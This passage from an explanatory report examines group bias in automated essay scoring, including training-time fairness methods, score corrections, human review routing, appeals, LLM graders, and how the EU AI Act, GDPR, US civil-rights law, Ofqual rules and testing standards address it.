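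The essays also helped when the model had guessed the writers' race wrongly, as it did about two-thirds of the time. The sets of wrongly guessed essays were more than twice as large as the others, so the comparison is uneven. Still, this result makes it unlikely that the essays helped by capturing how Black or Hispanic students write.

Badola and colleagues say they don't know why the essays helped. The improvement may be luck. An engine that minimises squared error should roughly reproduce the average score of its training essays, which was 2.92, close to the test essays' 2.95. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations is therefore surprising and may be an accident of one training run. Retraining the original engine several times on the real essays alone would show whether the shift recurs.

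### Changing how the engine learns

A developer can add a fairness penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{average scoring error} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}$$

"Unfairness" can be any measure of the difference between groups, and a larger $\lambda$ gives it more weight. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the "price of fairness". Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019), in *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays*, applied such a penalty to the TOEFL, the GRE and Praxis, a test for teachers. They report that the penalty made the relationship between predicted and true scores depend less on a test-taker's group. The programme needs group records only during training, and then scores every essay with the same formula.

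The penalty has to measure the actual harm, though. In the science example with a single weight for grammar, the engine takes off about a quarter of a point per grammar error. Learners with many grammar errors score too low and learners with few score too high, but their average score is right, so a penalty on the difference between group averages would change nothing. A penalty on how far each learner's score is from the correct one would push the grammar weight towards zero.

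Adversarial training tries to remove information about the writer's group from the engine's internal representation of an essay. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the group from that representation, while the engine learns to score well and make those predictions fail. If training removed all information about the group, the scores would have the same distribution in both groups, even if the groups truly differed by 0.6 points. A developer can avoid this by also giving the adversary the human score, so that training targets group differences among essays with the same human score.

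In practice, this method often hides group information only partly. In some of the experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the researchers could still recover a fair amount of group information even though the adversary seemed unable to detect any of it. They warn against relying on the method for fairness.

Fan and Yun compared several methods on the same essays. The last column shows how far DeBERTa-v3 under-scored strong second-language essays relative to strong native ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

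| Training method | QWK | Under-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.103 |
| Reweighting | 0.732 | 0.094 |
| Adversarial | 0.701 | 0.071 |
| Contrastive, with matched essays | 0.756 | 0.062 |

The researchers' own contrastive method pairs a second-language essay with a native speaker's essay that has almost the same human score. It then trains the engine to represent those two as more similar to each other than either is to an essay with a clearly different score. This reduced the under-scoring by 40%, apparently without reducing accuracy. Some of the higher QWK may come from extra training, because the contrastive engine had an additional training stage and then eight rounds of training on scores, compared with five for the ordinary engine. The remaining under-scoring is about 0.3 points on a six-point scale.

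Matching on human scores also carries over the raters' faults. If raters mark learners down, the engine learns to treat a learner's better essay as equal to a native speaker's worse one. If raters are fair but noisy, the method could still overcorrect when the groups' averages differ, for the same reason that a fair machine can appear biased when groups are compared at equal human scores.

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested reweighting and adversarial training on models that predict students' performance instead of scoring their work. Neither method measurably reduced bias. At the strongest adversarial setting, one model lost 13 points of AUC, a measure of how well a model separates successes from failures.

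### Adjusting scores by group

A programme can also correct the engine's scores without changing the engine. In the invented exam where English learners average 2.7 from human raters and 2.6 from the machine, adding 0.1 to each English learner's machine score brings their SMD to zero. This takes little work, but it requires records of each student's group and a good-sized sample with human scores. With 50 learners, the standard error of the correction would be about 0.1, as large as the correction.

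A group correction would give identical essays different scores. If a learner and a native speaker both handed in the essay about closing the main street, the learner would get 0.1 points more. Yao and colleagues designed their penalty around the principle that the same scoring rules must normally apply to all test-takers. *Individual Fairness Evaluation for Automated Essay Scoring System* bases a test on the related principle that similar essays should get similar scores. A group correction violates both principles. A student whom the school reclassified as fluent would lose the 0.1 points even if their writing had not changed.

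There is a reasonable argument for correcting English learners' scores, since identical essays are rare and the engine already gives learners 0.2 points less than others with the same human score. But adding a constant is a crude correction, because it gives the same 0.1 points to a learner whose score was right and to one who lost half a point. Matching the averages can also lower learners' scores, as it would have in Texas, where the engine scored English learners slightly higher than human raters did.

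For pass-or-fail decisions, the correction is a separate pass mark for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites proofs that, for any of several common group fairness criteria, the most accurate rule that meets the criterion always takes this form. In the invented exam, lowering the learners' pass mark from 3 to about 2.73 would give students whom human raters passed the same 79% chance of passing in either group. But 45% of learners would then pass, compared with 38% under human scoring.

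Where no group records exist, some software infers group membership. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes a toolkit called OxonFair that can adjust decisions by inferred group. If the group were inferred only from the essay, identical essays would again get identical scores, but the programme would award points for writing that sounds like a learner's.

Corrections that apply to everyone avoid these problems and can still help particular groups. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) suggests adjusting the cut-off points that turn an engine's raw output into whole scores. The Texas engine under-scored white students on some essays, apparently because it gave too few high marks. A lower cut-off for the top mark would help strong writers in every group.

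### Sending uncertain scores to people

Hybrid scoring usually sends people the answers the engine is least confident about, as in Texas. In *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022), trained raters rescore every answer whose confidence is below a set threshold. A higher threshold catches more errors but costs more. In *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), Raikote, Randl and colleagues could leave 35% to 65% of short answers to the machine, depending on the dataset, at a QWK of at least 0.80. People had to score the rest.

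High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct score. In *What a difference two years make* (2026), researchers accepted the AI scores for 212 of 252 physics exams because those scores barely changed when they repeated the scoring. But the software could misread a student's handwriting the same way each time, which made a wrong score look reliable. *CHiLLER* (2026) reports that the accuracy of confidence values varied strongly between courses. One poorly adapted grader gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that only asked for full marks.

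Groups can differ in how often their work is sent to human scorers. An engine's confidence is likely to be lower on writing unlike its training data, so it may send more answers from a group with few examples in that data. It will also send more from a group whose work often falls between two marks. Extra human review helps these students if people score their work more accurately than the engine does.

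Routing does not send a group's work to human reviewers when the engine scores it wrongly but confidently. Suppose an engine makes errors on 20% of learners' answers and 10% of other students' answers. Routing catches a third of the errors on learners' answers and two-thirds of the errors on other students' answers, and reviewers correct every error they see. The error rates fall to 13.3% and 3.3%. Both groups are better off, but errors are now four times as common on learners' answers as on other students' answers, up from twice as common.

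Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five image and text datasets, none of them from education. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy, and from 77% to 95% for the group with the second lowest. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group fell as the model answered fewer cases, because its most confident answers for that group were the most likely to be wrong.

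Jones and colleagues got better results by first training the model to reduce error for whichever group had the most. This made accuracy similar across groups, and routing then improved it for every group. An exam board should therefore fix large differences in accuracy before it relies on the model's confidence to find the remaining errors.

Review also depends on the reviewers. If human scores replace the engine's for a typical share $r$ of a group's responses, the average penalty that remains is:

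$$(1-r)\,b_{\text{engine}} + r\,b_{\text{human}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of points the engine or the human raters wrongly take off. Suppose the engine takes 0.2 points off learners' essays and people rescore a quarter of them. With fair raters, the average penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.15 points. If the raters take off 0.3 points, it rises to 0.225, and sending them more of these essays would raise it further.

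Human raters aren't always more accurate than engines. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found that engines outperformed individual human raters on every measure for French certification essays. In one of its two collections, each rater's score typically made up half of the official score, which should have favoured the raters. Replacing an engine's score with one person's can therefore reduce accuracy. Averaging the two is safer because, if their errors are independent and equally large, the average has half the error variance of either score. But averaging with a fair rater's score removes only half of the engine's bias.

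The hardest answers need more than one reviewer. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had three experts judge each of 2,100 scoring decisions about students' mathematical explanations. Three small LLMs all reported lower confidence where the experts disagreed. Low confidence therefore marked difficult work, but a single reviewer's verdict on that work may also depend on chance.

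### Appeals

An appeals system relies on students, parents or schools to find the errors. Li and Zafar (2023), in *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, found that men at a large public university were 18.6% more likely than women to get a grade changed in their favour. Their surveys suggest that men ask for changes more often. In an experiment where participants could pay for a regrade, men were willing to pay more, which Li and Zafar attribute partly to differences in confidence.

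Men asked for regrades more often than women, but this left them better off only when regrades were cheap. When regrades were expensive, men were more likely than women to lose money. Lowering the fee helps students who can't afford it, but it can also increase the advantage of those who ask most readily.

Appeals can create a gap between groups even when every review is correct. Suppose an engine under-scores 10% of essays in each of two groups. If 40% of the affected students appeal in one group and 10% in the other, and all of them succeed, 6% of scores remain too low in the first group and 9% in the second. The Texas districts that paid for thousands of reviews had a similar advantage. Automatic review of borderline essays avoids this because nobody has to request it. When successful appeals cluster on one question, a programme can also recheck everyone's answers to it.

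### Language models that users can't retrain

A school that uses GPT or Claude can change the prompt, adjust the scores or have someone check them, but it can't rebalance the training data or add a fairness penalty.

Changing the prompt takes little effort, but the results have been disappointing. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 combinations of rubric detail, information about the usual spread of grades, and instructions on how to score. Some prompts included a warning that LLMs tend to bunch marks in the middle. The best combination depended on the university, so a school would have to test prompts on its own students' work. The Hechinger Report suggested telling GPT-4o to "give out more perfect 6s". That might help, though GPT-4o gave no 6s even when a prompt included how common they are.

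Jadhav and colleagues found that their models penalised informal and non-native English despite instructions not to. They conclude that schools need deeper changes, such as further training of the models on varied writing styles. Open-weight models allow such training, but Gayed's model still favoured speakers of European languages after further training on human-scored essays.

A school can also fit a correction formula to a sample of human-scored work. The formula can correct overall severity and spread out scores that bunch in the middle. It can't distinguish between two essays that the LLM scored the same, so if one of them lost a point for its style, the formula won't restore that point.

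Routing is harder with a commercial LLM because suppliers often withhold the probabilities behind its answers. Scoring each response several times is an alternative, but it multiplies the cost. Burleigh prompted each model for a confidence rating. Correct decisions had higher ratings than incorrect ones 86% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 76% for GPT-5.4 nano and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where chance is 50%. The Gemini model used only three different confidence values, which made its ratings nearly useless for routing.

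Burleigh simulated sending the uncertain decisions to a larger LLM instead of a person. The best pair of models reached a kappa of 0.802 at 76% lower cost than the large model alone, which reached 0.819. Review by a second LLM is cheap, but the second model may share the first one's bias. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, passing essays with non-native phrasing from Llama to Qwen would have left two-thirds of the penalty in place.

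## What do laws and testing standards require?

Most of these remedies cost money and some reduce accuracy, so whether anyone adopts them may depend on the rules. As of late 2026, several laws and professional standards require checks for differences between groups. None sets a numerical limit, and almost none requires publication of the difference between human and machine scores.

### The EU AI Act

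The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which under Annex III include those used to evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that grades can shape a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. A badly designed system could also continue past discrimination, for example against women, disabled people or ethnic minorities. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers suppliers outside the EU that sell there.

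Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its marks count towards a final grade, even if it only proposes them to a teacher. A system that gives students feedback is not high-risk unless teachers also use its reports to decide grades at the end of term. The Commission would exempt software that only averages existing grades, and tools that flag unusual patterns in a teacher's marking for a person to investigate.

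Many teachers grade with general chatbots, which their developers don't sell for that purpose. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A school that adopted ChatGPT to set final grades could become responsible for testing it, despite having no access to its training data.

Three of the supplier's duties bear directly on fairness and consistency:

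- **Data governance (Article 10).** The supplier must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will score.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. The school has to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority.
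- **Accuracy (Article 15).** The system must be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout its life. The supplier must state its accuracy in the instructions.

The Act's wording leaves a lot open. A training set can represent the population well and still contain few strong answers from a small group. Oversight may also achieve little if teachers defer to the system, as many of the Greek teachers seemed to do when they saw a harsh mark. The Act also doesn't specify how much an LLM's scores may vary between runs. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, but they are late.

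The Act requires the supplier's technical documentation to cover the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it will be used. The instructions for schools must include this information "when appropriate". Regulators can see the documentation, but the public has no right to it. For systems used in education, the supplier certifies its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies must assess its risks to fundamental rights, including which groups it may harm. Public authorities must also enter a summary of that assessment in an EU database. They can meet this duty by describing a risk without measuring it.

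None of these duties applies yet to scoring systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A supplier that lawfully sold a system before the new date can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The regulation doesn't settle whether retraining an engine every year, as Texas does, would count as such a change. The Act as passed in 2024 required systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030.

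The 2026 regulation also lets suppliers and schools use sensitive data, such as records of ethnicity, to look for bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must delete the records afterwards. Suppliers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias, but for schools this is optional, since the provision "does not create any obligation" on them. Schools are more likely to have the records, but one of the conditions forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties, which could stop a school from sharing it with its supplier for this purpose.

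### Data protection and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to scoring. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts that need such a decision, and laws that authorise it with suitable safeguards. A person who has consented or signed a contract can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

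Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a score that decides whether a student graduates would probably count as having a significant effect, but a mark on one piece of homework probably wouldn't. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a grading decision may still count as automated if a teacher accepts every grade the system proposes.

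The United Kingdom has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people, let them contest the result and let them obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

These rules give rights to individuals, but a student who contests one grade can't see whether the system marks a whole group down. Recital 71, an introductory passage of the GDPR, says organisations should prevent discriminatory effects, but it isn't binding and doesn't specify a test.

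### United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include almost all public schools. Other laws cover sex and disability. English learners are not a protected category as such, but in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) the Supreme Court found that a school district had violated Title VI by failing to help Chinese-speaking students who didn't understand English.

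A gap in test scores doesn't by itself violate Title VI. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about an English-only driving test, the Supreme Court ruled that individuals can sue under it only over intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still act against policies with unjustified unequal effects, known as disparate impact.

In *GI Forum v. Texas Education Agency* (2000), students challenged the graduation exam that Texas used at the time, and the court applied the disparate-impact test. It compared the groups' pass rates, and the evidence included a rule of thumb from employment law that each group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The court found a significant disparity but upheld the exam because it served a legitimate educational purpose and the students hadn't shown that an equally effective alternative existed.

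In the invented exam with a pass mark of 3, the English learners' pass rate is 71% of the other students' rate under human scoring and 64% under machine scoring. Both ratios are below four-fifths, so the rule can't separate the engine's effect from a gap that already existed. A comparison of human and machine scores would matter more at the last step, as evidence that human scoring was a fairer alternative.

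Federal enforcement of the disparate-impact test has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the test from its Title VI regulations. The Education Department has a separate rule for schools, but individuals can't enforce it in court, so it has little effect unless the department pursues cases.

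The ban on intentional discrimination also limits the available remedies. Adding points to one racial group's scores would treat students differently because of race, which is much harder to defend in court than changing an engine that scores everyone by the same formula.

Federal guidance offers little help. In November 2024 the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which gave examples of how AI in schools could break existing law but created no new duties. Two months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had directed the department to develop resources on non-discriminatory AI, so the document is a poor guide to what the department would now enforce. The department's July 2025 letter on AI explains how schools can spend federal money on it and reminds them to follow existing law, but doesn't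 prescribe a test for bias.

Federal law on state exams is more specific. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires them to be valid, reliable and consistent with recognised professional standards. States must also publish results by race, sex, disability, English-learner status and family income. The US Department of Education's guide for reviewing state exams gives human–machine agreement by student group as an example of evidence that machine scoring works. States therefore have a reason to measure this agreement, but they don't have to meet a set criterion or publish the figures.

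State laws on AI differ widely:

- **Colorado** passed a law in 2024 that covers decisions about educational opportunities and requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, including unequal effects. In 2025 lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026 to allow time for further changes, and that December a federal executive order criticised it by name. Schools there should check the current text instead of relying on early summaries.
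- **Texas** has a general AI law, in force since January 2026, that forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal effects alone don't prove intent.
- **California** has privacy rules on automated decisions that cover admissions and credentials such as diplomas, with compliance due from January 2027. They apply to larger businesses, not to public schools.

### England

In England, exam boards can't rely on AI alone to decide a student's mark in a regulated exam. Ofqual (2024) says it told them this in September 2023, partly because its rules require human judgment and partly because of the risk of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, notes in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person". The ban also covers assessments for regulated qualifications that schools and colleges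 mark themselves, but not ordinary homework.

On 16 July 2026, Ofqual updated its policy on regulating artificial intelligence. The announcement says the regulatory approach "remains the same". BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, reproduces it in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

The Texas system would break Ofqual's rules in England, because the engine alone sets about 72% of scores. People score the other responses, but that doesn't help a student whose essay no person has read. ETS's older GRE design, in which e-rater was used only to check a human score, is closer to what Ofqual allows.

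Ofqual is still studying the question. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper Ofqual published in January 2026, Joanna Williamson argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity, and that evaluations should check fairness across groups. She finds no general case yet for AI marking in high-stakes exams, and wants evidence specific to each qualification, its students and its question types. It is still unclear how much human involvement would be enough.

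Appeals are another obstacle. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that the current system of human review would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

Ofqual's Condition D2 requires exam boards to monitor their qualifications for features that could disadvantage students who share a particular characteristic. Boards must remove any disadvantage they can't justify and record any they think they can justify. The condition applies however a board marks the work, but it sets no statistical criterion and doesn't require the board to publish the record. The separate ban on AI as sole marker doesn't itself require anyone to compare groups.

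### Professional standards

The main professional code is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement. The latest edition dates from 2014, before schools had LLMs. It treats fairness as a foundation of testing, alongside validity and reliability.

Two standards in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* apply directly. Under Standard 3.8, those who develop or use tests with written answers should collect and report evidence that the scores are valid for relevant groups. Standard 4.19, on automated scoring, calls for a documented basis for the algorithm. Its comment adds that there should be evidence, before the system is used, that it doesn't introduce systematic bias against some groups. The *Standards* don't specify a fairness measure or a limit for one.

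Testing standards carry some legal weight, though they are not law, because the Every Student Succeeds Act requires state exams to follow recognised professional standards. A company that sells a marking tool directly to teachers doesn't have to follow them unless a contract requires it.

Guidance on automated scoring is more precise but voluntary. ETS's best practices name specific measures, including the standardized mean difference (SMD) for each group, and discuss the limits derived from the 2012 framework. The National Council on Measurement in Education, one of the sponsors of the *Standards*, has a group working on ethical standards for AI. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), written by members of the group, proposes ways to use AI responsibly. Some of these members work for ETS and Cambium. They know how scoring engines work, but their employers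 would have to follow any strict rule.

### Must anyone measure and publish group differences?

| Rule | Must anyone compare groups? | Criterion | Must the result be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Yes, the supplier | Accuracy for specific groups, with no limit | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | None | No |
| Title VI | No routine duty | Intent; for agencies, also unequal effects | No |
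| Every Student Succeeds Act | Yes, the state, for exam results | Results by group | Yes, but not human–machine differences |
| Ofqual's Condition D2 | Exam boards must monitor for disadvantage | Unjustified disadvantage | No |
| *Standards* (2014) | Yes, but not legally binding alone | Validity for relevant groups | Evidence should be reported |
| ETS best practices | Recommended | SMD and other measures | No legal duty |

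An engine can pass one fairness measure and fail another, and the rules don't specify which to use, so a supplier can choose one that its engine passes. An exam body or school district can prevent this by naming the groups, the measure, the minimum sample and the date of publication in its contract, before it sees any results. It should ask for each group's standardized mean difference (SMD) and for the difference in engine scores between groups among students with the same human score, corrected for rater error.
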